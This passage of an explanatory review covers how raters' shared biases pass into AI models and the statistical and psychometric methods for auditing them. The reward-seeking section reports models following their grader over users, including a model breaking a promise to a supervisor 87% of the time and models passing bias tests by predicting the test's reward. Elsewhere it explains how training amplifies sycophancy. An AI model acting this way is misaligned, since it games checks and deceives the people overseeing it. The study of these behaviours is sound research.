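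Using several supervisors doesn't solve this, since their disagreements don't reveal the error they share. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can determine which mix of supervisors to use. Their proofs apply to students that respond linearly to the labels, so they don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole neural network.

### How training can make a bias worse

A reward model can match its raters perfectly and still produce a chatbot that is more biased than they are. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false.

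In the idealised version of chatbot training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the user tend to get larger multipliers than answers that correct the user. When β is small, this works out as

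change in share of agreeing answers ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training. A chatbot that never endorses the false belief has a p of zero, so there is nothing to amplify.

Suppose a chatbot endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores half a point higher than every correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters then have a mild preference for agreement, choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 29% if β is 1, to 65% if β is 4, and to 97% if β is 10.

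If the Bradley–Terry model accurately describes raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, the gap in rewards learned from those choices equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. Log-odds give strong preferences a lot of weight. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average reward is slightly higher for correcting the user, so light training would reduce sycophancy.

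Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

Researchers tested whether the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting responses predicts a chatbot's behaviour. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward models favoured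 agreement and decreased on the others. The same optimisation can therefore strengthen a bias on some questions and weaken it on others, and an overall average could hide this.

The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Real reward models can also exaggerate their raters' tastes before any chatbot is trained on them, as the earlier results on jargon suggest.

### Judging the essay or predicting the raters

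A model trained on essay scores could learn to judge essays or to predict how the raters would score them. Paul Christiano and colleagues called the second kind of model a "human simulator" in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when people can't check its answers. Both models give the same score to an essay that the raters judge correctly. For the padded essay that deserves a 4, the model that judges essays gives a 4 and the human simulator gives a 5.

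The raters' average is also 5, so every padded essay in the training data favours the simulator. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting a supervisor's labels should produce perfect imitation. But the model that judges the essay may be easier to learn. If pretraining has already produced a good internal measure of essay quality, a few labels may be enough to connect that measure to the scores, whereas a simulator also has to learn the raters' quirks.

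Burns and colleagues saw signs of both stages. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But they could only find that moment by checking against the correct answers, which an auditor who has only the raters' labels can't do.

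Evidence from a real training run suggests that reinforcement learning can push models in the wrong direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models do what they believe their grader rewards or what their users and developers want. As with the essays, the two can't be told apart while the grader rewards what users and developers want.

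To change what the models believed, the researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's automated grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

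To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most comparisons, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to how that version was trained, and it did lean more towards users than the original model. But the same result could occur if the method somewhat overstates the grader's influence.

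They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between users, leadership and other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

The most striking result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its work. Here the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version of the model, the figures were 40% and 24%.

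Training that explicitly encourages models to exploit their tests had a similar effect. In one open model, it increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These experiments used an automated grader, so they don't show directly that models learn to copy human prejudices. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. But if models learn to follow human raters, or reward models trained on those raters' choices, in the same way, they will have an incentive to reproduce a bias even when they could avoid it. Such a model could also do well on a test for bias just because it predicts that the test will reward unbiased answers.

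## What can disagreement among raters reveal?

When several people label the same items, their disagreements contain information about their errors. Statisticians use the patterns in these disagreements to correct a model's test score for the raters' noise, and even to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. Most of these methods assume something about how the raters' errors are related, and a shared bias usually violates that assumption.

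### Correcting for noise

A noisy panel makes a good model look bad, because even perfect scores can't match random errors. Test theorists deal with this by comparing the model with each essay's true score, the average that an endless supply of comparable raters would give. Their measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (model's mean squared error against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

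A model that predicts every true score exactly gets 1, and one that gives every essay the average score gets 0.

Nobody can observe true scores, but two ratings per essay are enough to estimate both parts of the formula. Subtracting Ann's score from Ben's removes the essay's true score and leaves only the difference between their errors. If those errors are independent and equally variable, the average squared difference is twice the error variance of one rater. Averaging the two scores halves that variance, so the corrections are:

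error variance = ½ × average of (Ann's score − Ben's score)²

error against the true scores = error against the two-rater average − ½ × error variance

variance of the true scores = variance of the two-rater average − ½ × error variance

Suppose the average squared difference between Ann's and Ben's scores is 1. The error variance of a single score is then 0.5, and that of their average is 0.25. If the model's mean squared error against that average is 0.45, subtracting 0.25 leaves an error of 0.20 against the true scores. If the averages have a variance of 1.25, the same subtraction gives a true-score variance of 1. The PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.20/1 = 0.80, whereas the uncorrected version, R², is 1 − 0.45/1.25 = 0.64.

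Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested the correction on 10,000 simulated essays with known true scores. They created four groups of raters, whose scores correlated with one another at 0.40 in the worst group and 0.80 in the best. One scoring system had an R² of 0.80 against the true scores. Against the average of two raters, its R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the raters, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

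Only some of the essays need a second rating, but Loukina and colleagues recommend getting one for at least 1,000 essays chosen at random. With 100 essays and the worst raters, some estimates were around 1.6, although the true value can't exceed 1.

The correction assumes that rater errors are random, average zero and don't depend on the essay. A shared preference for long essays violates this assumption, but it doesn't show up in the difference between Ann's and Ben's scores, because any extra point they both gave cancels out. The correction then counts that point as part of the true score.

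Suppose half the essays are long, and the raters' shared bias adds a point to each of those. Suppose also that the scores the essays deserve have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to length. A model that gives every essay its deserved score plus the raters' bias has a PRMSE of 1. A model that gives every essay just the score it deserves has a PRMSE of only 1 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.6, because the "true score" in PRMSE includes the shared bias, and the model is therefore a point away from it on half the essays.

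PRMSE can still show that a model predicts the panel's opinion better than a single member does. In the example where the model's PRMSE is 0.80, a single rater's would be only 0.50. But the model may do better only because it is less noisy.

### Can raters certify a model that is better than they are?

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, tried to show that a model is closer to the truth than its raters, using only the raters' labels. They calculated the highest accuracy the average rater could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's lowest accuracy is above the average rater's highest, the model must be more accurate.

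The limit on the raters comes from how often they agree. Two raters agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong, so

share of items they agree on ≥ share they both get right

Xu and colleagues assume that when one rater is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right too. This means that

share they both get right ≥ (first rater's accuracy) × (second rater's accuracy)

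Averaging over all pairs turns the product into the square of the average accuracy, which gives the first bound:

average rater accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

For example, raters who agree on 81% of items can't be more than 90% accurate on average. Strictly, the average agreement has to include each rater paired with themselves, which counts as full agreement and raises the limit. Xu and colleagues mostly use an approximation that leaves those pairs out, and the difference disappears as the number of raters grows.

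The limit on the model comes from comparing it with the raters' pooled label, such as a majority vote. The model can agree with the pool in two ways:

agreement = share both get right + share where the model repeats the pool's error

The model's accuracy has a similar breakdown:

accuracy = share both get right + share where the model is right and the pool is wrong

The first terms are identical, so the model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the pool if it corrects the pool's errors at least as often as it repeats them. Xu and colleagues call this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. A random guess is as likely to match the right label as any particular wrong one. But a model trained on the raters' labels may have learned their errors.

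They applied the bounds to published results for language models from 2015 to 2020 on three tasks. Two of the tasks were classifying the sentiment of a text, one with two possible labels and the other with five. The third was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Highest possible accuracy of the average rater | Lowest possible accuracy of the best model |
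|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two labels | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, five labels | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Inference, three labels | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The best models passed on two tasks, and would also have passed under the stricter limit that includes the self-pairs. After allowing for chance, Xu and colleagues were 99.99% confident in the result for inference, which had 10,000 test items, but only 62% confident in the result for two-label sentiment, which had 1,821.

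No model passed on the five-label task. The test compares a pessimistic figure for the model with an optimistic one for the raters, so these failures don't show that the models were worse than people. Only three people had labelled each text, and Xu and colleagues advise having more raters than possible labels.

### How a more biased model can pass

Suppose raters decide whether essays pass or fail, and length strongly influences them. The rule "long essays pass, short essays fail" gives the right answer for 80% of essays. Each rater independently follows the rule 95% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. A model trained on their labels follows the rule every time.

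Two raters agree if both follow the rule or both depart from it, which happens on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of essays. The square root of 0.905 is 0.951, so the average rater can be at most 95.1% accurate. The majority vote of five raters follows the rule on 99.9% of essays, so the model's agreement with the pool is about 1.00, and the model easily passes.

| | Average rater | Model that follows length | Model that is always right |
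|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority vote | 95% | 100% | 80% |
| Agreement exceeds 95.1% | – | Yes | No |
| True accuracy | 77% | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong where length misleads | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The model that is always right fails the test. The model that follows length is more accurate than the average rater, as the certificate implies, but it is also more biased, because the raters occasionally depart from the length rule and the model never does.

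Only the second assumption fails. The model that follows length repeats every error the majority makes. Its accuracy is 80%, far below its supposed minimum of about 100%.

Even the conclusion about accuracy could have been false. If length gave the right answer for only 40% of essays, all of this model's agreement figures would stay the same and it would still pass, but its accuracy would be 40%, below the average rater's 41%.

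Gold labels for a small sample would expose the problem, and Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some where possible. In a random sample of 50 essays, the majority would have got about ten wrong, and the model would have made the same mistake on all of them.

Xu and colleagues ran this check on two tasks with known answers, in which ten crowd workers each looked at 100 images and picked the most common colour or shape. Their better shape model was right on 89.5% of the images that the majority got wrong, and a weaker one on 57.9%. But these models were trained on computer-generated images rather than the workers' labels, so they could not have picked up the workers' mistakes.

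### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

An older family of methods estimates each rater's accuracy separately. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records compiled by different observers who make mistakes, where the true entries are unknown. The method treats the right answer as a latent (hidden) class. It starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater gives each label when a given class is the right answer. It then uses those error rates to revise the likely answers, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

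A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo make pass-or-fail decisions, their errors are independent, and each is equally likely to err on good and bad essays. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1)

If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of essays, Ann and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives

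(2 × Ann's accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Ann is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo. Taking the negative square root would instead make them right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the method also needs to assume that raters are usually right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to AI judges and used the majority vote to choose between the two solutions.

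The crucial assumption is conditional independence. Among essays that deserve to pass, Ben must be equally likely to fail the ones Ann failed and the ones she passed. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived the general formulas for three medical tests and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence does not hold.

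The raters who favour long essays violate this assumption. Each pair agrees on 90.5% of essays, so the formula estimates every rater's accuracy at 95%, although the real figure is 77%. If an auditor adds the two models as extra raters, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for the model that follows length and 80% for the one that is always right. The formula treats length as the hidden right answer because length best explains the labels.

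This explanation also fits the labels perfectly, because the raters' departures from the length rule really are independent, so no check of how well the statistical model fits could detect the mistake. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that such checks can also be unreliable in less extreme cases.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why latent class models tend to overstate raters' accuracy. Suppose the model's hidden class differs from the truth, and the truth adds no information about the labels once the hidden class is known. Then the estimated error rates can't be higher than the real ones, as long as the labels are at least somewhat informative about the hidden class.

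Spencer gives the example of a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a poor grade. From the three answers alone, the latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of the graduates who had received a D or an F. The university's records showed that the question had missed 26.2%. Graduates who hide or forget a bad grade in one answer are likely to do so in the next, and the model treats consistent answers as accurate.

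An analysis of three hearing tests given to 666 people produced a similar result. The latent class model estimated the first test's false-positive rate at 12.9%, but comparison with a gold standard gave 40.1%.

### Two raters and two populations

Labels from two raters on a single population don't provide enough information to determine the raters' error rates. Two yes-or-no labels have four possible combinations, whose shares add up to 100%, so they give only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each rater, and the share of items for which "yes" is correct.

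In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) solved this by adding a second population with a different share of positive cases. The second population supplies three more numbers and, if the error rates are the same in both populations, only one more unknown, so six numbers determine six unknowns. As before, prior knowledge has to rule out a mirror-image solution in which the labels are mostly wrong.

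They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a study in a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% missed among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by a bacterial culture.

Hui and Walter suggest that the two populations could be men and women. That would be a poor choice for an audit of discrimination, because their method assumes that the raters make errors at the same rate for both groups. Suppose two raters assess job applicants from groups A and B and agree on everyone, including 50 qualified members of B whom they both reject. The method would estimate that neither rater makes any mistakes and that B has fewer qualified applicants than it really does.

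The method has also been used on human judgments. Spencer describes its use on 411 American burglary and car theft trials in which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict. The estimates were that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted 1.2%. But the judge and jury saw the same evidence, so misleading evidence could have led them to the same wrong verdict.

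### Allowing for correlated errors

Statisticians can relax the independence assumption, but they must then specify which errors may be related. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients who each took five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth was a bacterial culture whose errors were independent of theirs.

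A statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the culture's specificity, the share of uninfected people it correctly cleared. The model's 95% intervals for specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of the simulations, probably because it tended to count infections that the culture detected and the blood tests missed as false alarms. Similarly, when an AI model has escaped its raters' shared bias, its correct answers can be counted as errors where they differ from the raters' answers.

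When Keddie and colleagues used a model that allowed for correlated errors among infected patients, the intervals contained the true value 96.9% of the time. But they had specified in advance that the blood tests might share errors and that the culture didn't share them. An auditor would need similar knowledge, for example that one group of raters has no reason to share the others' preference for length. Even assuming independent errors produced smaller errors overall than treating the culture as perfect.

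AI judges on a panel are especially unlikely to be independent of one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that they share training data, model families and later training methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel with one judge from each of seven model families was worth only 1.93 independent votes. On one of the paper's four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method chose the right answer less often than a simple majority vote.

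Asking one AI model the same question several times doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated, so a standard latent class model produced biased estimates and overstated their certainty.

If the raters' errors may be related in any way, the labels alone reveal nothing about how many items are truly positive. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for AI judges, and the same argument applies to people. For example, the labels might follow the same pattern for qualified and unqualified applicants, and then any share of qualified applicants from 0% to 100% fits the data. Assuming that qualified applicants get at least as many positive labels on average as unqualified ones doesn't help, because the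 two patterns could still be identical.

Outside information about accuracy can narrow the range. Suppose gold labels show that raters accept at least a proportion a of qualified applicants and reject at least a proportion b of unqualified ones. If they accept a share w of all applicants, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ share truly qualified ≤ w / a

In the earlier example, the raters accepted 40% of group B. If a is 80% and b is 95%, between 37% and 50% of the group is qualified. That range still includes both the case where the raters were right and the case where they rejected 50 qualified people. Both a and b also have to apply to group B itself, because accuracy measured on everyone could hide errors that fall mainly on one group.

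### What logic alone can show

Some conclusions need no assumption about how errors are related. If two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, they can't both be right. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build an alarm for inaccurate judges. The user chooses a minimum accuracy that every judge should reach on every kind of answer. The method then checks every possible total for how many questions have each kind of answer as the correct one. If no set of totals would allow all the judges to reach the minimum, at least one must have fallen short.

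His example uses 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, in which a judge can prefer A, prefer B or declare a tie. One judge was a panel of the benchmark's creators, and the other was GPT-4.

| | Prefers A | Prefers B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose the user requires each judge to be right on more than two-thirds of the questions where A is correct, and likewise for B and for ties. GPT-4 chose A four times, so it could meet the standard only if A was correct on at most five questions. It declared three ties, so it also needed there to be at most four real ones. The creators chose B ten times, so they could meet the standard only if B was correct on at most 14 questions. Those limits add up to 23, but there were 25 questions, so at least one judge must have missed the standard, whatever the right answers were.

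Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any standard above 46% would set off the alarm, but this appears to be a miscalculation. If the right answers were 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both judges could have been right on at least two-thirds of each kind of answer.

The alarm never goes off by mistake if the calculation is correct and every question has a right answer. But it doesn't identify which judge is at fault, and it can't show that judges who agree are wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) adds that an auditor can include a suspect answer key as one more judge. An alarm may then mean that the key is wrong.

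For the essays, the auditor could compare the majority vote with the model that is always right. They disagree on 20% of essays, and at most one of them can be right each time, so at least one must be wrong on 10% or more of the essays, but the auditor can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The model that follows length agrees with the majority on 99.9% of essays, so this comparison would hardly ever flag it.

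## What can the methods used to test exams for fairness show?

A student may get a low mark because of weak writing, a hard question or a harsh marker. Psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological measurement, has methods for separating these causes, and researchers now apply them to AI models that score essays or label comments. These methods can show precisely where a model and its raters differ, but they can't show which of the two is biased without an anchor, something already known to treat the groups alike.

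### Separating severity from ability

The many-facet Rasch model treats each score as the result of several separate influences, or facets. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to hate speech. For an exam, the same formula is

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores. Ability describes the writer, difficulty the exam question and severity the rater. The threshold reflects how hard it is for any writer to move up from a score of k − 1 to k. If ability is 2, difficulty and severity are both 0.5 and the threshold is 0, the log-odds are 1, so the rater chooses the higher score 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1.5 would choose it 50% of the time.

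A program finds the values that best fit all the scores. As long as the raters mark some of the same essays, it can work out that Ann is harsher than Cleo and raise the scores of the students whose essays Ann marked to make up for it. The standard version assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes may be unrealistic.

The model can recover only relative severity. Adding 1 to every rater's severity and 1 to every writer's ability leaves each probability unchanged, because the two additions cancel. Harsh raters marking good essays can therefore produce the same scores as lenient raters marking poor ones. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) likewise argue in *A Different View on DIF* that it makes no sense to say that an item's difficulty is 2, only that it is harder than another item by some amount. Analysts have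 to choose a zero, for example by setting the raters' average severity to 0, and no data can prove that choice wrong.

A shared preference for long essays goes undetected in a similar way. If Ann, Ben and Cleo all add a point to long essays, the program treats the people who wrote them as better writers.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that whether a model looks harsh or lenient depends on the baseline used. Twelve AI models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human markers and the harshest 189 points below. When Sunkavalli measured from the models' own average instead, their order and the 219-point range between them stayed the same. But 11 of the 12 models were harsher than the human markers, a result that generous human marking would also have produced.

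Measuring the average difference between a model's scores and the human scores on 100 essays, then subtracting it from the model's scores on other essays, reduced the models' typical error on those other essays from 191 points to 160. This correction is useful if the human scores are right on average, but if they are too high or too low, it gives the model the same error.

### Testing a question for bias

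A question shows differential item functioning, or DIF, if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. A maths problem about cricket, for example, might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that a difference in results isn't enough to establish DIF, because the groups may differ in ability. DIF is a reason to inspect a question, but it doesn't prove that the question is unfair.

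Since nobody can observe ability directly, test designers often match people by their total score on the same test. This is circular, because a bias shared by every question also affects the total. Suppose all five questions on a test are harder for group B by the same amount. A pupil from B who gets three right is then likely to be more able than a pupil from A who gets three right. Matching by total score therefore compares stronger pupils from B with weaker pupils from A, and the two groups do equally well on every question. Under the Rasch model, the greater ability of the pupils from B exactly offsets the extra difficulty they face.

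One solution is to use anchor items, questions that the designers assume work the same way for both groups. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions. The first three are fair, while the fourth and fifth are easier for group B by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. An advantage of 0.8 raises a 50% chance of success to 69%. Suppose the groups are equally able on average, and the designers mistakenly choose the fifth question as their anchor.

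| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | B's lead in average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real advantage to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Estimate with Q5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows predict exactly the same answers. But in the second, the three fair questions appear biased against B, and B appears more able. If all five questions had favoured B by 0.8, any of them would have been a bad anchor. The analysis would have found no bias and put B 0.8 ahead in ability.

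Some methods choose an anchor from the data. The method in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) selects the explanation with the smallest total bias, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the table, the total is 1.4 for the first row and 2.6 for the second, so the method correctly selects the first. If all questions distinguish strong pupils from weak ones equally well, the method is certain to work when more than half of the questions are fair. It fails when the bias is spread evenly across the questions, because the explanation with the smallest total then contains no bias.

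Another method, purification, removes suspicious questions from the matching score and repeats the DIF test. Wallin and Huang point out that this works only if the remaining questions are fair, and they list widespread DIF as an open problem.

Trusting the majority can also be a mistake when the bias is uneven. Bechger and colleagues imagine a three-question arithmetic test given to pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. The difficulty of the second and third questions relative to each other is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of the first relative to those two differs. If biased questions are always a minority, the second and third should be the anchor. The content experts in the example prefer the first, a plain subtraction that both groups should find easy, because the second requires a rule about the order of operations that confuses some primary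 pupils.

The two choices of anchor fit the data equally well, but half of the second group passes with one and only about 10% passes with the other. An auditor faces the same choice when five raters agree with one another and a model disagrees with them. The raters are the largest consistent set, but they could still be unfair.

Students can be matched on an anchor that includes evidence from outside the test, so that the question under investigation no longer helps to determine who counts as equally able. Williams (1997), in *The "unbiased" anchor*, combined a set of apparently unbiased questions with the course grades that teachers expected their students to get, after finding that these grades worked similarly across sex and race groups. But teachers' expectations are human judgments too. If teachers underrate the same students as the test does, matching students on the expected grades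 will still hide the bias.

### When the raters supply the matching score

Researchers have extended DIF to algorithms under the name differential algorithmic functioning. The test compares an algorithm's decisions for people from different groups who are equal on a "fair" variable, which the analyst has to choose. For an essay-scoring model, an obvious choice is the essay's true score, as in PRMSE. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) tests whether automated scores differ between groups when true scores are equal.

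Comparing essays with equal true scores, instead of equal individual ratings, keeps noise in the ratings from looking like bias in the model. Suppose true scores average 3 in group A and 4 in group B, and noise makes up 20% of the variance of ratings within each group. Among essays that a rater scored 4, the average true score is 4 in group B but only 3.8 in group A, where more of those essays were rated above their true scores. A model that predicted every true score perfectly would therefore seem to favour B by 0.2 points among these essays.

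It doesn't remove shared bias, because the true score includes it. If each bias is a fixed number of points per group, the test measures

apparent bias = model's bias towards a group − raters' shared bias towards it

Suppose the raters take half a point off every essay by a non-native speaker and score native speakers correctly.

| Model | Its real effect on non-native speakers | What the test finds |
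|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | −0.5 | 0 |
| Has no bias | 0 | +0.5 |
| Is twice as harsh as the raters | −1 | −0.5 |

The test detects no bias in the model that copies the raters and equally large biases in the other two, although one of those is fair and the other is the most biased of the three. Wallin and Huang describe the same limit for exam questions. Without an anchor, analysts can tell that two questions have shifted relative to each other, but not which one changed.

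Some proposed standards for AI scoring have this problem. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, Debelak and Ziegler (2026) treat expert ratings as the "gold standard" and expect a fair model's average error against those ratings to be close to zero in every group. The unbiased model in the table would fail, because its scores for non-native speakers are half a point above the raters'.

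The same difficulty arises with real data in Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hate speech. They used an existing dataset in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. They estimated how hateful each comment was from these answers, held those estimates fixed, and placed nine AI models on the resulting scale. All nine identified hateful features more readily than the median person.

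They also tested whether the models' severity depended on the group a comment targeted. The difference was statistically significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

These results show that the models' standards differ from the raters' by an amount that varies by target, but not that the models are biased. If the raters were too tolerant of anti-Muslim comments, the human scale would underestimate how hateful those comments are, and an unbiased model would look oversensitive. Sachdeva and Boudol ask who should set the measurement scale, and whether a scale that people set will carry over to AI models.

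### Two machines and their human raters

The testing company ETS has studied such differences for years in its essay-scoring program, e-rater. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compares e-rater's scores with human raters' by gender, ethnicity and country. In a 2014 summary for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, Bridgeman and colleagues report that average human and e-rater scores were almost identical for most groups. The notable exception was test-takers from mainland China, who got much higher scores from e-rater than from people. Test-takers from Taiwan, who share a language with them, didn't, so language alone can't easily explain the gap.

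One explanation is that e-rater was at fault. According to The Hechinger Report, a US education news organisation, e-rater also tended to give higher scores than people did to students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Some students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that e-rater scored highly but human raters recognised as off-topic, in which case the human raters' lower scores were right.

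Another possibility is that human raters are too hard on non-native English. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that e-rater seems to be less severe on language than human raters are. It comes from Ramineni and Williamson's (2018) *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, a follow-up study of whether the gaps on the GRE reflected faults in e-rater, in human scoring or in both.

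Ramineni and Williamson combined statistical methods with human review. The raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might refuse to give a high score to a fluent essay that ignores the question, while a weighted sum lets fluency make up for other weaknesses. This difference could explain how a gap arises, but deciding which score is right also requires a view of what the test should measure. Most people would side with the raters on an off-topic essay, but the right deduction for a few missing articles ("a" or "the") is less obvious.

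ETS used e-rater to check human scores on the GRE instead of averaging e-rater's scores with them. Ramineni and Williamson say that this prevented the gaps from harming test-takers' scores. The check protects test-takers from e-rater's errors, but not from a bias that the human raters share.

The Hechinger Report describes a more recent experiment in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. GPT-4o is a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it the same six-point scoring guide that the expert raters used, but no scored examples.

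| | Human average | GPT-4o average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

The difference for white, Black and Hispanic students was about 0.9 points. Johnson and Zhang concluded that the extra penalty for Asian Americans "doesn't seem fair". Neither the human raters nor GPT-4o knew the students' race, although either could have reacted to features of the writing that vary by group.

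The extra penalty could also be a side effect of how GPT-4o used the scale. Human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, and GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American students had the highest human scores, so a narrower range of scores would lower theirs the most. If GPT-4o shrank all differences between essays by a third, whoever wrote them, an essay 0.6 points above the human average would be 0.4 points above GPT-4o's average. That would give it a 3.2, the same score Asian American students received.

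Shrinkage may not be the whole explanation. If white, Black and Hispanic students had different human averages, it should have produced different penalties for them too. A DIF analysis could help by comparing Asian American students with others who had the same true score. But any remaining gap could mean either that GPT-4o underrated the Asian American students or that the human raters overrated them.

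According to The Hechinger Report, another automated scorer, built on an earlier language model called BERT, gave Asian Americans' answers on a reading test higher scores than people did. If human raters always favoured Asian American students and the machines were unbiased, both machines would score those students lower than people do. The opposite results suggest that at least one machine is biased, or that the human raters' bias changes from one test to another. The tests and raters were different, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

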